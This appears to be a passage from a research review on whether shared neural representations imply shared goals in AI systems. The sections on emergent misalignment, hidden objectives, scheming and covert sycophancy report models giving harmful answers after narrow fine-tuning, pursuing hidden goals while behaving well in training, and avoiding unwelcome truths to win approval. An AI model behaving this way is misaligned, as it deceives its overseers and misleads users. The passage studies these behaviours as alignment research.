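Other scores don't help, since the average canonical correlation and the normalised Procrustes similarity are also 0.999 in the equal-variance case. Separately trained networks usually differ by far more than 0.001, so a difference of this size would not stand out from harmless ones. This is an extreme case of the mismatch between scores and function described earlier.

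### Successor features

Some systems reuse one set of features for many goals by design. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take in each state of its environment, and its rule for choosing actions is its policy. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, consider tasks that differ only in their rewards. They write the expected reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a as

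r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′)·w.

The same φ serves every task, and each w defines a new task. Their example is an animal that values food and water differently as its hunger and thirst change, although the food and water stay the same.

Any reward can be written in this form, because one of the features could be the reward itself. The form is useful when a modest number of features can express many rewards.

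An agent also has to look ahead. The value of taking action a in state s and then following policy π is the expected sum of later rewards, each discounted by a further factor γ below 1. Since w is the same at every step, it can come out of the sum:

Q^π(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]·w = ψ^π(s, a)·w,

where φ₁, φ₂ and so on are now the feature vectors at successive steps. The vector ψ^π contains the successor features, which are the discounted amounts of each feature that the agent can expect. When the reward changes, the agent can re-evaluate an old policy by multiplying its ψ by the new w.

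However, ψ depends on the policy. For example, a corridor might lead to a fork with food on the left and water on the right. Both animals have the features φ = (food, water), but one's policy is to turn left and the other's is to turn right. With γ = 0.9, stepping forward from the corridor has successor features of (0.9, 0) for the first animal and (0, 0.9) for the second. A layer that encodes what is likely to happen next will therefore differ between the animals in a way that reveals their goals, even though a layer that encodes only what is present could be the same in both.

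An agent with several stored policies can pick whichever action has the highest ψ·w under any of them. Barreto and colleagues prove that, if the stored values are exact, the resulting loss compared with the best policy for the new task is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (largest length of φ) × (distance from the new w to the nearest old one).

So old policies are a good basis for a new goal if the new goal's weights are close to those of a goal the agent has already learned. If the weights are far apart, the guarantee is weak even though the features are the same.

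In one experiment, an agent crossed four rooms and could pick up three classes of objects on the way. The reward for each class was a random number between −1 and 1 that changed every 20,000 steps, over 250 tasks, so the agent could have to avoid objects it had just learned to collect. Agents with successor features earned more than twice the average return of a method that reused whole policies, even when they had to learn the features φ from the first 20 tasks. In another experiment, a simulated robot arm trained to reach four targets also improved at reaching eight others.

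*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) applies the same separation to human judgments of language model answers. A reward model scores each answer, and the larger the gap between two scores, the more likely a person is to prefer the higher-scoring answer. The system learns general features from many people's comparisons. For a new user, it freezes those features and fits only that user's weights, which takes just a few comparisons. In experiments with language models, the system's advantage over a single reward model for everyone grew with the number of raters and how much they disagreed.

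When two users' reward models have exactly the same features and differ only in how they weight them, any similarity score between their feature layers is perfect. Yet if one user's weights are the negative of the other's, the models disagree about which answer is better in every pair. Different goals can therefore share all their features, but these systems were designed to keep features separate from weights, and ordinary training doesn't enforce that separation.

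### When the objective changes the features

A network may not keep features that its objective doesn't need. System A's value depends only on whether the request was fulfilled, so training could drop its approval feature without hurting performance. Training could likewise drop system B's request feature. On the two training options, the two systems' remaining units would have identical activations, giving a CKA of 1. Over all four combinations of feature values (0 or 1), the units would be uncorrelated, giving a CKA of 0.

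Even when the features stay the same, a difference in goals can show up in later layers. Linear CKA between the values that A and B compute is 1 on the two training options, but adding the third option lowers it to about 0.04. Finding a difference in goals this way requires comparing layers close to the decision, using inputs on which the goals differ.

Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, show that a learning method can strongly shape features. They trained two agents to find the goal in a maze. One used DQN, which estimates the value of each action and takes the best one. The other used PPO, which mainly adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly. The networks were identical except for their final parts, and both agents learned to solve the maze.

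A two-by-two grid shows the kind of structure the researchers looked for. The start is in the bottom left corner and the goal is in the top right. The other two cells are mirror images, each one step from the goal, but the correct move is up from the bottom right cell and right from the top left. A representation organised by value should treat these two cells alike, while one organised by action should separate them.

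In the full maze, DQN represented mirrored states similarly, while PPO represented states with the same best action similarly. These groupings overlap little, since only 5% of the pairs with the same best action were also mirror images. A third agent estimated values like DQN but gathered experience like PPO, and its representations followed the DQN pattern. The learning objective therefore seems to be the main cause of the difference.

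Both agents had the same reward and reached the same goal, so a difference in representation is not good evidence of different goals. The PPO result does suggest that layers organised around actions would differ between agents with different goals, because those agents act differently in many states. This is an inference, since Halvagal and colleagues varied the algorithm and not the goal.

The number of tasks matters as well. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities, identified only by code numbers. Each of seven tasks required a different geometric fact, such as the distance between two cities or whether two line segments cross. Networks trained on different single tasks arranged the cities quite differently. For example, training on distance produced a thread-like shape, and training on angles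 produced a surface. A linear map could still recover the cities' coordinates from most of these arrangements.

Training on several tasks made the networks' representations more similar, even when two networks had no task in common. When each network was trained on two or three tasks, the average CKA between networks with no shared task levelled off at about 0.85 in most of the layers Park compared. This supports the multitask argument of Huh and colleagues in a setting where the underlying world is known, although all the networks had the same architecture. It also suggests that broadly trained systems could share features despite having different objectives, while narrowly trained ones may not.

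*Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) made a similar comparison with 48 networks, each trained to compute one of 16 properties of permutations. The results suggest that the representations reflect mathematical relations between the properties. Among networks trained on four properties each, average CKA was only 0.07 higher when there were four related pairs between their sets than when there were none. The difference was positive in seven of 12 comparisons, so the data can't establish an effect.

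Shared features don't guarantee that later training will use them. Park added 100 invented cities to the Atlantic and fine-tuned a network that had already learned all seven tasks. Fine-tuning on some tasks led the network to represent the new cities in the same way as the old ones, so it could use them in other tasks. When the fine-tuning data included distance questions, a linear map that worked for the old cities misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much. A comparison of the old cities alone would not have shown how the network represented the new ones.

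### Reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) provide a closer test of different objectives in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained three kinds of reward model from each of six pretrained language models in the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families: one on human judgments of helpfulness, one on judgments of harmlessness, and one on both. They used three seeds for each combination, which gave 54 reward models.

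The objectives produced nearly opposite preferences on some tests. The table gives the average share of cases in which the model scored the right response highest.

| Test | Right response | Trained for helpfulness | Trained for harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (AlpacaEval Hard) | Better answer | 95.6% | 15.9% |
| Dangerous requests | Refusal | 0.2% | 95.8% |
| Safe requests that sound harmful (XSTest) | Answer | 91.4% | 5.8% |

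For each model, Tanwar and Atanasova selected the neurons with the highest average activation on data for its objective, usually the top 10%. About 50% of the selected neurons were the same in the helpful and harmless models, compared with 30% for random neurons drawn in the same proportions from each layer. (They define overlap as the intersection divided by the union, which would make 6.7% of all neurons shared. They also put the shared neurons at under 5%, so the 50% may instead be a share of each set.)

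This overlap is weaker evidence of shared features than it looks, because both models start from the same pretrained network, and a neuron that is active on most text will be selected for both objectives. Comparing with random neurons from the same layer doesn't control for that.

Switching neurons off gives better evidence that they matter. Without its selected neurons, the harmless model lost 12 percentage points on harmlessness tests and improved slightly on helpfulness tests. The helpful model lost 7 points on helpfulness tests and gained about 5 on harmlessness tests. In the model trained for both, the researchers compared the neurons selected for both objectives with those selected for only one:

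| Neurons switched off in the combined model | Change on harmlessness tests | Change on helpfulness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for both objectives | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Selected only for harmlessness | −1.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Selected only for helpfulness | 0 points | −0.8 points |

Tanwar and Atanasova then tested whether the shared neurons have the same function in both models. They copied the neurons' activations into the combined model, once from the helpful model and once from the harmless model, and checked whether the two changes moved accuracy in the same direction. The agreement score runs from −1 (always opposite) to 1 (always the same). On harmlessness tests, it was −0.5 for shared neurons and 0.375 for random ones. On helpfulness tests, it was close to zero for both (−0.04 and 0.09).

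They conclude that the shared neurons encode conflicting information. That is plausible for harmlessness but not well supported for helpfulness. Training changed both what the shared neurons contribute and how the model combines them, so these models don't fit the simple picture of fixed features with new weights.

### Fine-tuning that produces broad misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues demonstrated it with insecure code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) describes follow-up work from 2025. Turner and colleagues extended the finding to bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Soligo and colleagues found similar directions associated with misalignment in separately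 fine-tuned models, and intervening on those directions suppressed the misaligned behavior in other fine-tuned models too.

The change to the model can be very small. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's original weights and trains a small addition to some of its weight matrices. In the smallest version, which *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adopts from earlier work on emergent misalignment, there is a single addition of rank 1. Up to a scaling factor, it changes a layer's output from Wh to

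Wh + (a·h)b.

The term a·h is a weighted sum of the model's existing activations, and b is the direction in which the result is added. The layers before this addition don't change, so on the same text their activations are identical in the original and fine-tuned models, with a CKA of exactly 1. This is the closest real counterpart to systems A and B, because it adds a new readout to existing features.

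Other results suggest that this kind of fine-tuning builds on existing features. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could use a model's activations on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterward. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. A steering vector for honesty, taken from the original model, lowered the rate to between 21% and 24%. It also raised the fine-tuned model's score on an honesty test from 46% to between 75% and 79%, above the original model's 56%.

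The paper concludes that fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that the old direction still has much of its effect. A vector 45 degrees from the ideal direction would still have 71% of its length along that direction, so successful steering doesn't rule out a considerable rotation.

Haseeb and Tahir asked whether separately fine-tuned models also rely on the same components. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each on one of the three kinds of bad advice. For each copy, they computed a direction from misaligned and aligned responses, using the same method as for a steering vector. They ranked 368 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, by how far each head's fine-tuned output pushed the original model along that direction.

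Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. If the rankings were random, the expected number would be about 0.001. But the copies come from the same model, so their rankings would probably be related even if the copies had learned different things. The directions also come from the same 50 pairs of responses, all written by the copy trained on medical advice, so the directions could partly reflect style.

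Replacing the top five heads' outputs with those of the original model reduced misaligned answers much more than replacing random heads from the same layers:

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These percentages are imprecise because they come from 16 answers to each of nine prompts, but the drop is large for finance and sports. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Copying their outputs from one fine-tuned model to another recovered an average of 59% to 119% of their effect on which of two fixed responses the model favoured.

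Models with similar components and similar rates of misalignment may have different goals. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behavior across eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in which kinds of misalignment they showed.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues studied goals more directly by training a language model to have a hidden objective and then having it audited. Such an audit examines what the model's choices promote. A high similarity score between this model and an ordinary one couldn't show that, since both may contain the features that the hidden objective uses.

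Researchers do not yet seem to have measured layer-by-layer similarity between systems known to have different goals. The helpful and harmless reward models would be good candidates, because they rank responses to many requests in opposite orders and each kind exists in three versions with different seeds. Researchers could check whether CKA or mKNN is lower between models with different objectives than between models that differ only in seed, and in which layers any gap appears.

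## Arguments from shared representations to shared goals

Some researchers hope that convergence will make it easier to give AI systems the goals people want them to have. *Convergence of abstractions* states the idea briefly. People express their values in human concepts, so if a system's model of the world represents those values accurately enough, developers could build a fairly simple optimiser around the model and point it at that representation. It calls this far from a sufficient plan. The argument has three premises:

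1. Capable networks share concepts with one another and with people.
2. Human values are among those concepts, or have a short description in terms of them.
3. Training can make a system pursue what a chosen concept refers to.

If all three premises are true, developers who choose the same goal could each train their systems to have it, and the systems would then share that goal. Similarity scores provide evidence mainly about the first premise.

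### Natural abstractions

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021) proposed a reason to believe the first premise. He hypothesized that most systems affect distant parts of the world only through a small amount of information. For example, a kettle contains an astronomical number of molecules, but someone across the kitchen only needs to know how much water is in it and how hot it is. He also hypothesized that these summaries are the objects and concepts people ordinarily use, and that a wide variety of learners will arrive at roughly the same ones.

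This is a weaker claim than the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because two networks can both have a concept of "kettle" without placing it at the same distance from "teapot". It is therefore consistent with the finding that vision and language models agree on broad groupings but much less on fine distinctions. However, values may depend on fine distinctions, such as the one between persuading people and manipulating them.

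Shared concepts could also come from similar training data and methods rather than from the structure of the world. By analogy, sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes because both swim fast through water, but an octopus hunts in the same water with a very different body. Concepts that networks share because of their training might not stay shared if developers changed the data or methods, for instance by replacing much of the human text with long reinforcement learning.

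### Are human values natural concepts?

Wentworth distinguishes human values from their inputs, the things people care about. In a comment on *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Implications and Evidence*, he gave at least an 85% probability that his hypothesis is true and the inputs are natural abstractions. He was less certain that "human values" are themselves a natural abstraction. In the previous section's terms, the inputs are features, and values also include the weights people give those features. A network could have accurate concepts of pain, freedom and fairness without any compact concept of how people trade them off.

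Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, traces most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, to whether the natural abstraction hypothesis holds. As Wentworth understands him, Yudkowsky expects AI systems to think in concepts alien to people wherever it matters. A system that cared about "humans" would care about its own version of the concept, and might replace people with something that fits that version and takes fewer resources. Wentworth agrees that a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable if AI concepts were that alien, but he puts only about a 10–20% chance on Yudkowsky being right about them.

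A commenter on the essay, apparently Yudkowsky, gives a different account of which concepts an AI would share with humans. The commenter accepts that an AI may well share human concepts for predicting the natural world, such as "electron", but expects larger differences in concepts about actions, and the largest in "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. One example is "easy to understand", a category which a system that never experiences effort may lack. The commenter considers human values heavily reflective too.

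Another commenter replies that an outsider could learn what an alien species values or finds easy by observing it, without sharing any of its inner workings. This is a good reply for language models, which learn to predict text written by people. People's values influence what they write, so a model that represents those values should predict the text better. But this only leads the model to represent human values as facts about people.

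### Knowing a value without pursuing it

In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any final goal could in principle accompany almost any level of intelligence, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. On this view, skill at predicting the world and planning doesn't determine what the plans are for. Systems A and B in the previous section, which have identical features but different weights, are a small example.

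The thesis is about which combinations are possible, so it doesn't predict which ones training will produce. It matters here because it implies that a system can understand human values without having them. Representations do limit goals in one respect, since a system can't deliberately pursue something it can't represent. A richer model of the world therefore makes more goals available, including the intended one.

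Several commenters on Wentworth's essay also distinguish between representing a value and pursuing it. One expects AI systems that predict people to represent human values fairly explicitly, but sees little reason for those representations to be related to the systems' own goals. Another compares a system that follows instructions to be kind with an actor who plays a serial killer convincingly without any urge to kill. The first commenter still thinks the representations would give researchers a good target to start from, if they could find them and had a way to set a system's goal.

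The third premise is that developers have such a way. The commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, doubts that machine learning can robustly point a system in any direction its builders intend, even if the right concept is available, and suggests that more of the disagreement is about this premise. Wentworth, the main proponent of natural abstractions, apparently answers that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either, even with shared concepts. He mentions "retargeting the search", which would mean finding the part of a network that searches for ways to reach a target and changing the target directly.

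### Approval is a simple concept too

Optimists can reply that a goal should be easier to train in if the system can express it briefly in its own concepts. Wentworth likewise argues that if the faithful translation of a human concept is long, developers need very high precision to instil it. In an idealised model, each extra bit in a goal's description halves the weight the goal has before training. A 20-bit goal therefore starts with about a million times the weight of a 40-bit goal.

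A short description of the intended goal helps only if no unintended goal has an equally short one. Developers often train language models on evaluators' judgments, and any good model of people must include the concept "the evaluator will approve". That concept is probably about as natural as "this answer is helpful", and it predicts the reward better.

Suppose evaluators compare 1,000 pairs of answers and mistakenly prefer the less helpful one in 20 of them. The goal of approval would favour the evaluators' choice in every pair, while the goal of helpfulness would favour the other answer in those 20. If a system picks the answer its goal favours 99% of the time, each mistake multiplies the odds in favour of approval by 99. Together, the 20 mistakes favour approval by about 133 bits, so helpfulness would be the more probable goal only if its description were at least that much shorter.

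Actual training doesn't weigh goals this neatly, but the reward still favours approval wherever approval and helpfulness differ. A possible remedy is to include examples in which a careful check overrules the evaluator's first impression. By the same arithmetic, these would count just as heavily in favour of helpfulness.

In a video-game experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned an unintended goal. They trained it to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end. "The end of the level" is at least as simple a concept as "the coin", and the agent's training had not distinguished between them.

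Existing features can make harmful behavior easy to train in as well, as with the rank-1 fine-tuning in the previous section.

### Concepts that separate under optimisation

Two concepts can agree on almost every ordinary case and still lead to different choices when a system searches for extreme cases. Suppose people judge outcomes by a feature v, while a network's version of the concept is v + u. On ordinary inputs, v and u are independent, with variances of 1 and 0.01. The correlation between the two versions is then 1/√1.01, or about 0.995, so a test on ordinary inputs would hardly distinguish them.

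Suppose an optimiser changes the two features by a total distance r, so that √((change in v)² + (change in u)²) = r. It raises v + u the most by increasing both features by r/√2. Half of the improvement in the network's version then comes from u, which people don't care about, although u accounts for only 1% of that version's variance on ordinary inputs. If u is easier to change than v, u contributes more than half.

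Image classifiers label ordinary photographs much as people do, but an optimiser can find changes that people barely notice and that turn a confident correct label into a confident wrong one. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that images altered to fool one network often fooled networks that had a different design or were trained on different images. Networks can therefore share a concept that differs from the corresponding human one.

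Most of the similarity scores in earlier sections come from ordinary photographs and captions, so they don't show whether networks would still agree about concepts such as "helpful" or "harmless" on unusual inputs. A better test would optimise inputs to score highly on one network's version of the concept, then check whether other networks and people agree that the concept fits those inputs.

### Do language models' preferences converge?

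*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured the preferences of 23 language models directly. The researchers wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred, requiring an answer of A or B. They swapped the order of the options to balance out any bias toward one position.

They then fitted a utility for each outcome o, with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o), so that

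P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both variances are 1 and x has a mean one unit higher, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. Each model's 500 means form a vector, and the researchers calculated the cosine similarity between the vectors for every pair of models.

Similarity increased with MMLU scores, which served as the measure of scale. The researchers show this in a heatmap but don't give a single coefficient for the trend. In a second comparison, models with similar MMLU scores differed less in their utilities when those scores were higher. The researchers suggest that overlapping pre-training data cause this "utility convergence", and they compare it to the convergence of representations.

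Part of the trend could come from noise. Smaller models were less decisive and had more cycles in their preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. If two models have the same underlying preferences, but half of the variance in each model's fitted utilities is noise, their expected similarity is about 0.5. If a tenth is noise, it is about 0.9, even though the underlying preferences are the same. To separate the effect of noise from real convergence, researchers could measure each model twice and divide the similarity between models by the similarity between repeated measurements.

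The measured similarity also depends on which outcomes the models are asked to compare. Nearly any model that gives sensible answers will prefer a fall in poverty to an asteroid impact, and enough pairs like that will produce a high similarity even between models that disagree on harder questions.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such preferences depend on the task. Five models compared 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Each model's overall order was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. The changes were typically small, about 2.5 places out of 50, and were larger for animals and human lives than for world events such as nuclear war.

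Ratios between utilities were less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. When Claude Sonnet 4.6's task was a school essay, preventing changes to an AI's values ranked above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. This was true for two regions when the task was a video script, and for none in the other contexts.

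These results weaken claims about a model's exact values more than they weaken the claim of convergence, which Trhlik and colleagues didn't retest. Some effects of context were common to all five models. When comparing countries, for example, they all shifted toward the Global South for a video script and toward the Global North with no context. But on subjective questions about countries, the models differed in which region they favoured overall.

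Other studies question whether forced choices measure preferences at all:

- *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that two options were equal or that it depends. When asked for their stated preferences, models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time.
- *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that a model's choices fit several hidden rankings better than one. A single utility vector would then be a blend, and two models could have the same blend but different rankings behind it.
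- Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether the cultural values that surveys find in language models belong to the models or to the design of the survey, and found significant limitations in the survey method.

A consistent ranking may also have little influence on behavior. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average across seven models. But when they offered the preferred outcomes as incentives for better task performance, they found no reliable effect.

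### Preferences that models act on

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) had 20 models from ten providers carry out the options they chose. In different trials, a model picked one of two questions and answered it, or picked one of two occupational tasks and started work. The study also gave the models free time, with or without tools such as web search.

| What the models did | Agreement between models |
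|---|---|
| Chose and answered questions | Median rank correlation of about 0.79 across ten categories |
| Chose and began occupational tasks | Rank correlations of about 0.5–0.6 across nine sectors |
| Wrote about anything they liked | 84% of 400 essays labelled "contemplative" |
| Used tools for anything they liked | Different activities, such as drawing fractals or reading astronomy news |

The correlation of 0.79 is less impressive than it looks, because a little agreement can produce a high correlation across ten categories. Two models that agreed only on their favourite category and their two least favourite would have an expected rank correlation of about 0.65. Nearly all the models did share a favourite, a set of questions that the researchers had produced by working backward from the models' own free writing.

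On occupational tasks, strong models tended to resemble each other, and so did weak models. This doesn't fit the simple idea that all models approach one set of preferences at different speeds. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have been trained differently, or that some preferences appear only in capable models.

Huang and colleagues found that models agreed almost perfectly on stated values, far more than people do, but that the models' behavior often departed from those values. These results suggest that language models agree more in what they say they value than in what they do when they have tools and freedom to act.

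The cause of the agreement is uncertain. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that it comes from pre-training data, whereas Jiang and colleagues, also cited in *AI Revealed Preferences*, argue that training on human feedback rewards consensus answers. Wang and colleagues couldn't compare the models before and after training on human feedback. If that training is the main cause, the models' similar preferences partly reflect similar decisions by a few companies.

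### Counting arguments for scheming

Scheming means pursuing hidden goals while behaving well in training. One argument for expecting it is based on counting possible goals. In the general form given by *Counting arguments in AI safety*, an X is much more likely than a Y if a space contains many more Xs than Ys and there is no strong reason to expect a Y.

Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming examines the argument in detail. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training helps it avoid correction whatever the goal is. A system that isn't scheming has to have benign motives, so more possible goals lead to scheming than not. If training picked a goal at random, it would probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith relies more on a looser version of the argument, in which scheming deserves serious weight because so many routes lead to it, until someone explains why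 training would avoid them.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would wrongly imply that trained networks fail on new data, because far more functions fit the training data alone than fit both the training data and new data. In practice, trained networks often do well on new data. Training favours some functions over others, so there is no reason to assume that it is equally likely to produce every goal. This is a strong objection to the strict counting argument but a weaker one to Carlsmith's looser version, because showing that training has biases doesn't show that they favour the intended goal.

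Networks with the same representations could still have many different goals. Suppose every capable network had the same 100 features, and a goal gave each feature a weight of −1, 0 or 1. There would be 3¹⁰⁰ possible goals, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Convergence would determine which features a network's goals can refer to, but not the weights those goals give them.

A strong simplicity bias could narrow both. Only 200 of these goals use a single feature, while 19,800 use exactly two. With so few single-feature candidates, separate training runs would be more likely to end up with the same goal. That goal could be the wrong one, since the 200 include a goal that gives weight only to approval as well as one that gives weight only to fulfilling the user's request.

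Whether a preference for simplicity outweighs the greater number of scheming goals depends on how long the goals are. Suppose there are 1,000 scheming goals for every intended one, and each extra bit again halves a goal's weight. If the scheming goals are ten bits longer, the odds of scheming are about even, since 1,000/2¹⁰ is close to 1. If they are 20 bits longer, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 against scheming, and if they are the same length, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour. Nobody knows the real lengths. Carlsmith points out that the difference could favour scheming, because a schemer's goal can be very simple, whereas the intended goal has to capture what people want.

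Training data also constrain a schemer's goal less than they constrain the goals of other systems. If a system directly pursues approval, an example that rewards helpfulness over approval can change its weights. A schemer that recognises training would respond correctly to the example whatever its final goal, so training on the example would do little to change that goal. Additional data would be more useful before a system can scheme.

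### Matching each other and matching what people intended

Even strong evidence that models share goals would not show that those goals are the intended ones. Wang and colleagues labelled questions by how likely the person asking was to find an honest answer unwelcome. All 20 models avoided the questions most likely to have unwelcome answers. The pooled effect was −310 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, so a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one about one time in seven.

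The researchers call this covert sycophancy, and suggest that training on human approval taught models to choose other questions to avoid displeasing people. The size of the effect is uncertain because the models often disagreed about how to label the questions. Developers are unlikely to have wanted the effect, so if training on approval did cause it, it is an example of models from separate companies converging on the same proxy.

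Mazeika and colleagues report more disturbing preferences. Their estimates imply that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They got this figure by fitting curves of the form U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives. Because utility depends on the logarithm of N, a modest error in utility becomes a large error in the number of lives. With a = 0.5, a utility gap of 1.15 gives a ratio of ten. Since utilities shift so much between contexts, the direction of this preference is more credible than the exact ratio.

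Low agreement between models can still show that at least one of them doesn't closely match a target ranking, although high agreement can't show that any of them does. If two models' preferences are both close to the target, they must also be close to each other. A rank correlation of 0.5 between two models means an angle of 60 degrees, so at least one model must be 30 degrees or more from any single target ranking, and its correlation with that target can be at most 0.87.

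The same limit applies when developers use one model to check another, or take a majority vote among several. Both methods catch errors that one model makes and the others don't. If all the models avoid unwelcome truths, the majority answer will avoid those truths too.

Measuring whether a model matches what people intended requires a separate account of what they intended. Mazeika and colleagues used a language model to simulate a citizens' assembly, with profiles drawn from United States census data. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2% of test choices, and fine-tuning raised this to 90.6%. Because the citizens were simulated, their votes may reflect the language model's assumptions about people. On open-ended questions, Llama named its own highest-utility option 36.6% of the time before fine-tuning and 30% after. Fine-tuning therefore changed its preferences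 in forced choices without making those preferences guide its open-ended answers more often.
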